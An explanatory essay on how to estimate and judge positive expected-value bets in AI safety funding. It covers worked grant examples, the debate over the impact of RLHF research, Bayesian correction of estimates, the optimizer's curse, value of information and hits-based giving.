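# Positive expected-value bets in AI safety: how to make them and how to judge them

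## What a positive expected-value bet is

A positive expected-value bet is an action whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, average out to a gain. The most likely outcome may still be failure. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, often make such bets. For example, a foundation might fund research that will probably produce nothing useful, or an engineer might take a job at a company whose products worry her, hoping to change how it builds them.

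In 2024, users of LessWrong, a web forum where many people in AI safety write, argued about one of these bets. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in a deal that included a seat on OpenAI's board. Some users thought the grant was so clearly a mistake that the people behind it should have no further say in AI safety decisions. This raised a more general question: if people lose their roles whenever a decision ends badly, who will still make bets that are good on average but likely to fail? To judge the grant or the case for penalties, we first have to define "good on average" and specify whose information it is based on.

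### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method from the organisation that used to call itself Open Philanthropy, contains a convenient pair of examples. One $1 million grant is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. Another $1 million grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The sums are:

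Certain grant: 1 × 500 = 500

Risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500

Coefficient Giving regards the two grants as equally promising. Whether a funder should accept this much risk is a separate dispute. The risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of preventing none, so 500 is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and not a forecast.

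The philosopher Fred Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, writes out the general form. In slightly different notation, for an action *a* with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ,

EV(*a*) = V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | *a*) + … + V(Oₙ) × Pr(Oₙ | *a*)

where V(O₁) is the value of the first outcome and Pr(O₁ | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if someone does *a*. Values can be negative, and this matters a good deal for AI safety, where a project may backfire. Suppose the risky grant also had a 5% chance of causing 4,000 deaths, with the chance of no effect falling to 85%. Its expected value would drop by 200, to 300 deaths prevented. It would still be a positive bet, though a worse one than the certain grant.

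### Positive compared with what

If zero represents doing nothing, a sum above zero means that the action is better than doing nothing. That is a low bar for anyone with a budget, because the same $1 million could be spent elsewhere. The value of its best other use is the grant's opportunity cost. Suppose another charity would prevent 600 deaths with the money. Each of the imaginary grants above then has an expected value of +500 deaths prevented compared with leaving the money in the bank, but −100 compared with giving it to that charity. Staff time and political influence also have opportunity costs, which organisations are more likely to forget because they don't receive a bill for them.

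Funders seldom know the best alternative use of their next million, so they compare proposals with a threshold instead. Coefficient Giving has what it calls a bar for impact, the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. A proposal that would do some good can still fall below that bar.

Comparing alternatives also takes less work than valuing each one. SPE's *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, written for petroleum engineers, points out that a decision-maker needs to identify the best alternative, which is possible without knowing what any of them is worth. A foundation choosing between two research teams with the same goal can pick the more able and cheaper one without estimating how much either will reduce the risk from AI. But when the foundation decides whether to fund that kind of research at all, the alternative may be malaria nets, and comparing the two requires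 a common measure, even if it is rough.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

We can judge a decision *ex ante*, by what the decider knew or could reasonably have known at the time, or *ex post*, by what happened afterwards. The two judgments can differ in either direction. Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives the example of someone who applies for an attractive job and doesn't get it, which is no reason to skip the next opening. It also describes someone who drives uninsured for a year without an accident, which was a poor decision even though nothing went wrong.

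The distinction is standard in decision analysis, the methodical study of how to make hard choices. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, helped pioneer the field and named it in 1964, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*. In the table below, a laboratory must decide whether to delay a new model by a month for safety tests. Suppose the delay would do little harm compared with what an untested model might do, so testing is the better bet ex ante.

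| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision:** the laboratory delays the release and runs the tests | The tests reveal that the model can plan cyberattacks, and engineers fix the problem before release | The tests find nothing, and a less careful competitor wins the laboratory's customers during the delay |
| **Bad decision:** the laboratory skips the tests to meet its launch date | The model turns out to be harmless, and the launch succeeds | Criminals use the model to break into hospital computers |

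In each row, the decision is the same and only luck varies. Anyone who judges by results alone will praise the laboratory that skipped its tests and got lucky, and criticize the one that ran them and got unlucky.

Judging a decision by its results also has practical problems. *What's a Good Decision?* (ELITE Leadership Institute, 2016) points out that managers may need to assess a decision long before its results appear. A worse problem is that they usually can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so a result that looks good may be worse than what any other option would have produced.

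Poker players call judging a decision by its result "resulting", and they consider it a mistake. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses poker to show that a correct play can lose any single hand and still make money over many. But the guide describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This is wrong as a general rule, because expected value depends on the size of the prize as well as the odds. A player who must put in $10 for a 20% chance at a $90 pot should do so even though she will lose four times in five, because her expected gain is (0.2 × $90) − (0.8 × $10) = $10. The same reasoning applies to the risky $1 million grant. If funders backed only projects that would probably succeed, they would rule out most of the bets this report discusses.

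### Whose information counts

"What the decider knew, or could reasonably have known" covers more than one standard. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses in which an act can be wrong, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the things the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe were true.

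Ex post judgement resembles the fact-relative sense. Ex ante judgement must use one of the other senses, and the purely belief-relative sense is too lenient. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that it would let a person escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth for which she has overwhelming evidence. It would also mean that a reckless optimist never makes a bad bet, because she always believes the expected value is positive.

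Judging a bet by the evidence a person had is better than judging it by her beliefs, but she can keep that evidence thin by never asking questions. A more demanding version of the ex ante standard therefore adds what a reasonable inquiry would have turned up. Suppose a funder pays for a safety team at a laboratory because the director has promised that the team can block releases. She sincerely believes him, so the grant passes if judged by her beliefs. If the contract on her desk gives the team no such power, the grant fails on the evidence. If the contract does give the team that power, but one call to a former employee would have revealed that the laboratory broke the same promise last year, the grant passes on the evidence she had but fails on what a reasonable inquiry would have found. The National Academies describe a similar standard, "factual competence", under which decision-makers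 should examine their beliefs and gather what they need to make them as accurate as possible. Inquiry is itself a bet, because how much is reasonable depends on the time and money it takes and on what it might change.

### Jackson's three drugs

A good decision can mean choosing an option that you know will not turn out best. Kiesewetter quotes a medical example of this from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

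She should give the safe drug, even though she knows that one of the other two would cure him completely. This means she can't use the usual excuse for a choice that falls short, that it looked like the best one at the time. She also isn't picking the drug most likely to be best, since each of the two dangerous drugs has a 50% chance of being best and the safe drug has none.

Later philosophers added numbers to the case. Feldman gives the patient a worse disease and makes the safe drug a certain cure with side effects. Michael Zimmerman keeps the skin complaint and makes the partial cure certain. Both versions add the option of giving no drug. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reproduces Zimmerman's figures.

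| Option | Values in Feldman | Expected value | Values in Zimmerman | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | +75 for certain | +75 | +40 for certain | +40 |
| Either dangerous drug | +100 or −100, at 50% each | 0 | +50 or −100, at 50% each | −25 |
| No drug | −50 for certain | −50 | 0 for certain | 0 |

The safe drug is the better choice on either set of numbers. With Feldman's numbers, a laboratory test that could tell Jill which drug is the cure would let her count on +100 instead of +75, so the test is worth running if its downsides total less than 25 units. Skipping such a test would be a fault in her decision even if the patient did well.

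Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, including ones she doesn't know. They say Jill ought to give whichever drug is the perfect cure, though she isn't to blame for giving the safe drug. Kiesewetter replies that this gives her no guidance, because she doesn't know which drug is the cure. A doctor who followed this view would also have to avoid the safe drug, because she knows it is only second best. His reply seems right for people making a decision, and it also applies to people who judge the decision later.

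The case does not prove that expected value alone determines which action is right. Zimmerman thought it supported something close to that, because a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Smith responds with a case about another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. A reliable colleague tells Harry that withholding treatment does not maximise expected value, but Harry has no probabilities for comparing the two treatments, and either might leave the patient without the use of a hand. The worst outcome is −30 without treatment, and −110 or −160 with it, depending on the treatment. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would withhold treatment, even though he knows this does not maximise expected value. By Zimmerman's reasoning, avoiding the worst outcome would then be the true standard of right action, until an even cruder rule replaced it in the same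 way. Smith concludes that the argument is defective, and she does not recommend avoiding the worst outcome as a general theory.

Feldman's more basic objection is that nobody can calculate expected value in practice. He counts at least 24,000 drugs that a real doctor in Jill's position could prescribe, before doses and combinations, and each choice has thousands of possible outcomes that would each need a value and a probability. This is a serious objection to using expected value as a literal procedure. It is a weaker objection to judging decisions ex ante, because we can still ask whether the decider compared the serious options sensibly on the evidence she had. Coefficient Giving concedes that it cannot calculate expected value precisely. It often approximates it by asking how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it would do if it were badly misguided.

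### Doing nothing is also a bet

In both sets of numbers, "no drug" is an option with its own value, which need not be zero. In Zimmerman's version, the untreated patient stays ill permanently, which Zimmerman happens to score as 0, so a dangerous drug, at −25, is worse than no drug. In Feldman's version, going untreated has a value of −50, and a drug with an even chance of killing the patient is 50 better than doing nothing but 75 worse than the safe drug. Compared only with doing nothing, that drug is a positive expected-value bet, but a doctor should still not prescribe it, because the safe drug is better.

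Likewise, a foundation that turns down a proposal is betting that the project would have failed or done harm, or that the money will do more good elsewhere. A researcher who refuses a job at an AI company is betting that whoever takes it will do no worse than she would, or that her work outside the company will make up the difference. These bets may be sound, but they can also lose, and the loss is hard to see because nobody reports on a project that never began. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it can give the harm they cause more weight, but abstaining still has consequences to include in the estimate.

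Judgements of this kind are hard to make in AI safety. A poker player gets thousands of hands, but a foundation may get one chance at a board seat in a leading laboratory, and a single result is weak evidence of whether the odds were good. Results also come slowly, and Coefficient Giving expects some of the work philanthropists can support to take decades to show any. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the laboratory had never received the money. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so later successes could not make up for them.

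## Estimating the expected value

A funder who gets only one chance at a bet can't learn its odds by repeating it, so she has to estimate them beforehand. She can do this in six steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical $10 million grant that would pay for safety staff to work inside an AI company.

1. State the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the grant. If the company would have hired similar people a year later with its own money, the grant buys one year of their work. A researcher who moves to the company also stops doing whatever she did before, and that loss belongs in the estimate.
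2. List the possible outcomes, including harmful ones. The staff might find a dangerous flaw that the company then fixes. The company might ignore them. Or their presence might reassure regulators while the company carries on as before.
3. Choose a common unit. In AI safety the natural one is a change in the probability of a catastrophe. Let one unit be a cut of 0.01 percentage points, so that a gain of 2 units brings a 5% risk down to 4.98%. If the staff's work is worth 5 units but the company would have managed 3 of them by itself, the grant earns credit for 2.
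4. Assign a probability to each outcome: say 15% for a success worth +2 units, 10% for a harm of −1, and 75% for no effect. The expected value is (0.15 × 2) + (0.75 × 0) + (0.10 × −1) = +0.20 units.
5. Subtract the opportunity cost. If the best other use of the $10 million is worth +0.10 units, the grant's advantage is +0.10.
6. Test which input flips the answer, by changing one number at a time until the grant is only as good as the alternative.

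| Input | Estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 15% | 10% |
| Gain from success | +2 | +1.33 |
| Chance of harm | 10% | 20% |
| Size of harm | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the alternative | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The margins are less safe than they look because these numbers are hard to estimate. A careful person can probably tell a 15% chance from a 1% chance, but telling 10% from 20% is much harder when the grant has no close precedent. Smaller errors also add up. If the true chances are 12% for success and 14% for harm, the grant is worth (0.12 × 2) − 0.14 = +0.10, and it loses its advantage.

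Practice helps with some of these estimates. Coefficient Giving has its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time, which can show them whether they are too hopeful about a grantee meeting its goals. Tracking can't show them whether they are right about how much meeting those goals changes the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody observes that effect.

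### When the sign is in doubt

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an action helps or harms on balance, rather than about how much. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives two examples. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might produce economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or might leave less time to develop safeguards. In either case, a campaign could achieve its goals and still leave the world worse off.

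A footnote in the same account shows how much a risk of harm can lower a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, its expected value falls to 20 units, or one per $50,000, even though it is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. That can put it below the funder's bar. A funder who backs long shots can therefore tolerate many projects that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

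Sign uncertainty also weakens the argument that any attempt on a sufficiently important problem must be worthwhile. If the stakes are a hundred times higher than the funder thought, gains and losses both grow a hundredfold. A bet worth +0.20 becomes worth +20, and one worth −0.05 becomes worth −5.

Open Philanthropy responded by favouring grants that it was more confident would do more good than harm. It paid for research into which policy goals would help, for training and career support, and for advice to governments. These grants could also backfire, since someone who enters the field on a safety scholarship may end up building more powerful models. Even when Open Philanthropy admired a piece of work, it thought the work had probably improved the odds only slightly, and it usually had some doubt about whether the work had helped overall.

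Technical safety work can also do harm. It can speed up AI development in general, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. It can give false reassurance, as when a company releases a model because it passed tests that missed the real danger. Safety researchers can also lose credibility if they predict a disaster that doesn't happen or back a badly designed law, and officials may not listen to them next time.

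### The case of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers have argued for years over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a well-known piece of safety work, did this kind of harm. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to study the harder problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and thought researchers needed to get a basic version working first. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

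In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended this research as good on balance. It taught researchers how to build components that are also used in more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He thought the harm was small because safety researchers make up a small share of the people advancing AI, and because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

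In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT caught on largely because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

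The two then compared numbers and resolved part of their disagreement. The critic compared the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the launch had set Google and Microsoft racing each other.

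To get the harm done by RLHF research from either range, one must multiply the range by RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect, and again by the share of RLHF's effect that depended on safety researchers developing it early. If both shares are one half, Christiano's range shrinks to two to seven days and the critic's to two to four weeks. Halving either share would halve the estimate, just as halving the number of weeks would.

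Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner is itself a difference, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the total negative. He is right on both points, but the benefits and harms have to be measured against the same counterfactual. If safety researchers got RLHF a year early, the companies did too, and the bet was good only if the extra year did more for safety than for the race to build stronger models.

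Critics also worried that RLHF gives false reassurance, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, which can hide problems without solving them. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have hidden the same symptoms with cruder methods. The critic who had put the $10 billion figure on ChatGPT pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a sign that those cruder methods didn't produce a usable product. Another commenter blamed Sydney's behaviour on poor training data. Sydney is weak evidence for either view, since people outside Microsoft were guessing how the company had trained it.

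Later research has not settled how much sooner RLHF arrived because of Christiano's team. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls RLHF the standard way to align language models with human preferences. It responds to a 2025 result that when users want different things, RLHF can leave them much less satisfied on average than the best possible policy would, and its title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". This helps in judging how useful RLHF is, but not how much the team sped it up. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research, points to a different effect. It treats Christiano's writings as the main arguments behind the field's turn towards practical, empirical work. If that is correct, his influence on what other researchers chose to study may matter more than RLHF arriving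 a few weeks sooner or later, and it is even harder to quantify.

### Correcting an estimate with a prior

An unusually high estimate tends to be too high, even if it is honest. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test, where the average is 100. Some of that score was probably luck, so the best guess for a second test is below 150.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to giving in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. The correction is Bayesian, which means that it combines new evidence with a prior, a view of how valuable such projects tend to be before anyone has estimated this one. If *m* is the prior's mean and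 *s* its standard deviation (a measure of spread), and if the new estimate is *x* with an error whose standard deviation is *e*, then

corrected value = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate in which the more precise number gets more weight. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10 with an error of 3:

(0/1 + 10/9) ÷ (1/1 + 1/9) = 1

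Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10 has a standard error of 3. The corrected value is 1. With an error of 1 it would be 5, and with an error of 10 it would be about 0.1. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, larger estimates end up with smaller corrected values. For example, an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 is corrected to about 0.01. Karnofsky used this to argue against people who say that preventing human extinction is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success justifies a donation. He also objected to rough discounts, because someone who divides a wild estimate by ten to be safe may still be far too generous.

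The correction assumes that both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. In a comment on the post, Ord accepted the principle but thought this shape was wrong for some cases, including extreme ones. This objection is serious for anyone who funds long shots, because a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 10 practically impossible, which rules out huge successes before anyone looks at the evidence. But Coefficient Giving points to projects such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which started the Green Revolution and is now credited with saving about a billion lives. A prior that leaves room for successes like that would reduce some high estimates much less.

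The spread of the prior matters just as much. Another commenter, David Barry, started from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this figure belonged to the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. Nobody has good data on this spread for AI safety projects, and people don't agree on which projects to include. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't justify a particular prior and trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He also warned that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

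### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among several estimates adds another bias. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is because the highest estimate tends to be one that happened to be too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated. If you choose that option, its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. You have therefore overestimated it by at least as much as you overestimated the truly best option, for which the error averages zero.

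The more options you compare, the more you tend to overestimate the one that looks best. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. For example, if ten grants are each worth +0.05 units and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest estimate will be about +0.20 on average.

These figures assume independent errors of equal size and options of equal true value. Equal options are the worst case, because a funder will usually pick a clearly better option for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. The bias shrinks as true values move apart, but more slowly than first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard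 deviations.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the estimates for different options share the same errors. The value of every AI safety proposal depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, so a funder who overestimates that likelihood will overrate all of them. This won't distort her choice between two safety grants, but it will bias her toward either one over malaria nets.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they chose, but doesn't mean they chose badly. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But a grant to place staff at an AI company is much harder to assess than a grant for malaria nets, and unequal errors can change which option is the best choice.

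In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing from 15 well-studied projects and 15 speculative ones. The true values in each group had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied projects and 200 for the speculative ones. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative project 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate from all 30.

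Smith and Winkler propose the same kind of Bayesian correction as Karnofsky. With a prior mean of zero, it multiplies the well-studied estimates in their simulation by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. This correction saved more lives in the simulation than any of the simpler rules. The same weights would reverse the choice in the invented example. If the true values of grants of this kind have a standard deviation of 0.10 units, and the estimate for the safety staff has an error of 0.20, then +0.20 shrinks to +0.04. If the alternative's estimate has an error of only 0.05, its +0.10 shrinks to +0.08, and the funder should choose the alternative.

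The simulation assumes that speculative projects vary no more in true value than well-studied ones, which may be unfair to AI safety bets. If their true values vary four times as much, as their errors do, speculative projects deserve the same weight of 0.8. People who favour hits-based giving believe something similar, that the estimates differ so widely because the projects really do. A funder can't easily check this, because she sees only the estimates, which mix real differences with error.

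Ben-Haim objects more broadly that nobody knows where the probability distributions for the correction should come from. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable result, then choosing the option whose result could fall furthest short of its estimate, relative to the estimate's likely error, and still meet that minimum. In the invented example, the funder would choose the alternative if she needs at least +0.05 units and the safety grant if she needs at least +0.08. This method requires no prior, but the choice depends on the minimum, which the funder has to pick somehow.

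According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse and relies partly on close scrutiny of its leading charities. It does discount some weak evidence heavily. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the estimate rests largely on one experiment. Adding a full correction to such discounts could count the same doubt twice. Choosing by gut feeling is also subject to the curse, because the funder's feelings about which project is best contain errors too, and the funder still picks the project that feels best.

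### When to find out more first

When an answer depends on numbers this uncertain, a funder may do better to learn more before committing. The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected result.

If she could find out for certain how the grant in the invented example would turn out, she would make it in the 15% of cases where it succeeds and fund the alternative otherwise. The expected value would then be (0.15 × 2) + (0.85 × 0.10) = 0.385 units, which is 0.185 more than committing now. Since the alternative produces 0.01 units per $1 million, this knowledge would be worth up to $18.5 million, more than the grant amount.

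Real inquiries are less reliable. Suppose the funder could spend $1 million on a trial that places two people at the company for six months. The trial gives a warning in 80% of the cases where the full grant would do harm, but also in 20% of the cases where it wouldn't. She therefore gets a warning 26% of the time, and when she does, she switches to the alternative.

| What happens | Probability | Value | Contribution |
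|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, and the grant succeeds | 12% | +2 | +0.240 |
| No warning, and the grant does harm | 2% | −1 | −0.020 |
| No warning, and the grant has no effect | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Warning, and she funds the alternative | 26% | +0.10 | +0.026 |
| Cost of the trial | 100% | −0.01 | −0.010 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.236** |

The trial beats committing now, at +0.20, even though its false alarms stop one in five grants that would have succeeded. But it takes six months, and if the delay cuts the gain from a success from 2 units to less than 1.7, committing now is better. The delay could easily reduce the gain that much at an AI company about to settle its safety rules for the next model. The trial would also be a waste of money if the funder had already promised the company the grant, because no result would change what she did.

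Karnofsky complained that people who take estimates literally have no reason to pay for sceptical research into an option that looks far better than the rest, although that is when they need it most. Under his formula, the earlier estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to 1. If a second, independent analysis with the same error also comes out at 10, the corrected value rises to about 1.8, and nine such analyses would bring it to 5. But the prior implies that the second analysis is more likely to come out near 1 than near 10, which would save the funder from an expensive mistake.

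Some harms don't show up in a small trial. If a trial puts only two safety staff at a company, they are unlikely to reassure a regulator, so the trial might miss the false reassurance that a team of forty would create. Publishing a research method can't be tried out at all, because nobody can take the method back once it is public.

Waiting can sometimes provide the same information as a trial. Christiano thinks the best argument against the impact of his RLHF research is that he could have waited. Most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size, and he had underestimated the model size they would need by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have spent those years on methods that worked with smaller models and taken up RLHF later. But in 2017 he didn't know how large the models had to be, and he found out partly by building them.

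## How much risk of failure to accept

The invented grant for safety staff had an expected value of +0.20 units, but it also had an 85% chance of achieving nothing or doing harm. A risk-neutral funder ranks options by expected value alone, so she gives that 85% no weight beyond its effect on the average. Most people aren't risk-neutral with their own money. They would rather have $500,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $1 million, and they have good reason to. Defenders of risk neutrality in giving think helping others is different.

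### The argument for risk neutrality

The argument assumes that each life counts equally. If a grant prevents 5,000 deaths, the last person it saves matters as much as the first, so the result is ten times as good as preventing 500. By contrast, a person's second $500,000 improves her life less than her first, which is why she should prefer the certain sum.

Knowing how good each outcome is doesn't explain why a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths should be as good as preventing 500 for certain. That conclusion needs two more premises. One is that any single organisation is a small part of a large effort. If thousands of donors are fighting malaria and one of them backs a project that fails, the total number of deaths they prevent hardly changes.

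Independent risks also average out. One grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths will probably prevent none. A hundred such grants should produce about ten successes, usually between 4 and 16, and the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 38,000. Together they should prevent roughly 50,000 deaths, as many as a hundred grants that each prevent 500 for certain.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for her luck to even out. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that this matters less in ethics than in planning one's own life. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so luck can even out across all of them. He doesn't claim that this reply settles the matter, and it works only where many people make bets that don't all fail together.

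### How well the premises fit AI safety

AI safety has few large funders. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, described Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the biggest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, longtermists give priority to the far future, and both groups support a lot of AI safety work. A donor that large has to think about the whole field's budget because he provides much of it. If he goes bankrupt, other donors can't easily replace his funding.

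Money also has diminishing returns, even though every life counts equally. A field with $100 million will fund its best teams first, and the next $100 million will go to weaker ones. Suppose the good a field can do grows with the square root of its budget. Doubling the budget then multiplies the good by only 1.41. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling the budget and a 49% chance of wiping it out raises the expected budget by 2% but cuts the expected good by 28% (0.51 × 1.41 ≈ 0.72).

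How quickly returns diminish is debatable. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried said he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively. But he also thought people would have to invent more ways before the movement could use all the money it was going to have.

Many AI safety bets share assumptions. Ten projects may all depend on companies acting on warnings, or on dangerous systems arriving no sooner than 2035. If ten projects each have a 10% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. But when one success would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, the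 independent projects have the higher expected value, so a risk-neutral funder should choose them.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky argued for it in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $1 million, of which nineteen achieve nothing and one prevents 20,000 deaths. The grants prevent an average of 1,000 deaths each, twice as many as a safe grant of the same size that prevents 500.

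Karnofsky therefore rejected any rule that would have ruled out the greatest successes of the past, even if it was sensible elsewhere. So Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, agreement among experts or a case that it could fully explain in writing. He also wanted the person who knew a subject best to make most of the decisions, because committees tend to settle on ideas that nobody objects to. He admitted that such a funder would often look overconfident and might actually be overconfident. To guard against this, he wanted staff to state their doubts, study the case against their own ideas, and never deceive or coerce people for the sake of a good cause.

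He had several reasons to think this would work. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or win elections, so they can pay for work that is too early or too strange for companies and governments. Venture capitalists make most of their money from a few investments. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 20% of the deals made by the best venture funds produced 90% of their returns. These funds had more losing deals than some less successful funds, but they picked big winners more often, and their biggest winners returned about 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times at average funds. A funder who copies their failure rate without their skill at picking winners will lose money.

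Karnofsky's other reason was that risky philanthropy had succeeded before. Besides the Green Revolution, he pointed to Katharine McCormick, who paid for the early research that led to the contraceptive pill, and to the donors who built up the American conservative legal movement without being able to predict whether it would succeed. Coefficient Giving adds the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine when other scientists were sceptical.

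These examples were picked from the successes, so they may make the strategy look better than it is. Karnofsky raised this objection in a footnote. He replied that the pool of funders was not very large, because each of these philanthropists would probably have appeared on a short list of the most prominent funders interested in their issue before making the gift. That is a fair reply to the worry that there were thousands of forgotten failures for each success, but it doesn't provide a success rate, which the funder needs. If a hit is worth 20 ordinary grants and a miss is worth nothing, the strategy beats ordinary giving when one grant in 15 is a hit and loses to it when only one in 30 is.

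A better test would include the failures. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes one from 2018, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared seven vaccine programmes with malaria nets. Three of the vaccines were more cost-effective than nets, by about a factor of two if 60% of people were vaccinated and by up to 30 if smallpox vaccination was credited with full eradication. The other four did considerably worse than nets, and the Ebola vaccine, which came last, was 40 times less cost-effective. This is one small sample from one field, and malaria nets are unusually hard to beat. Still, it suggests a much smaller advantage from pursuing hits than the famous examples do.

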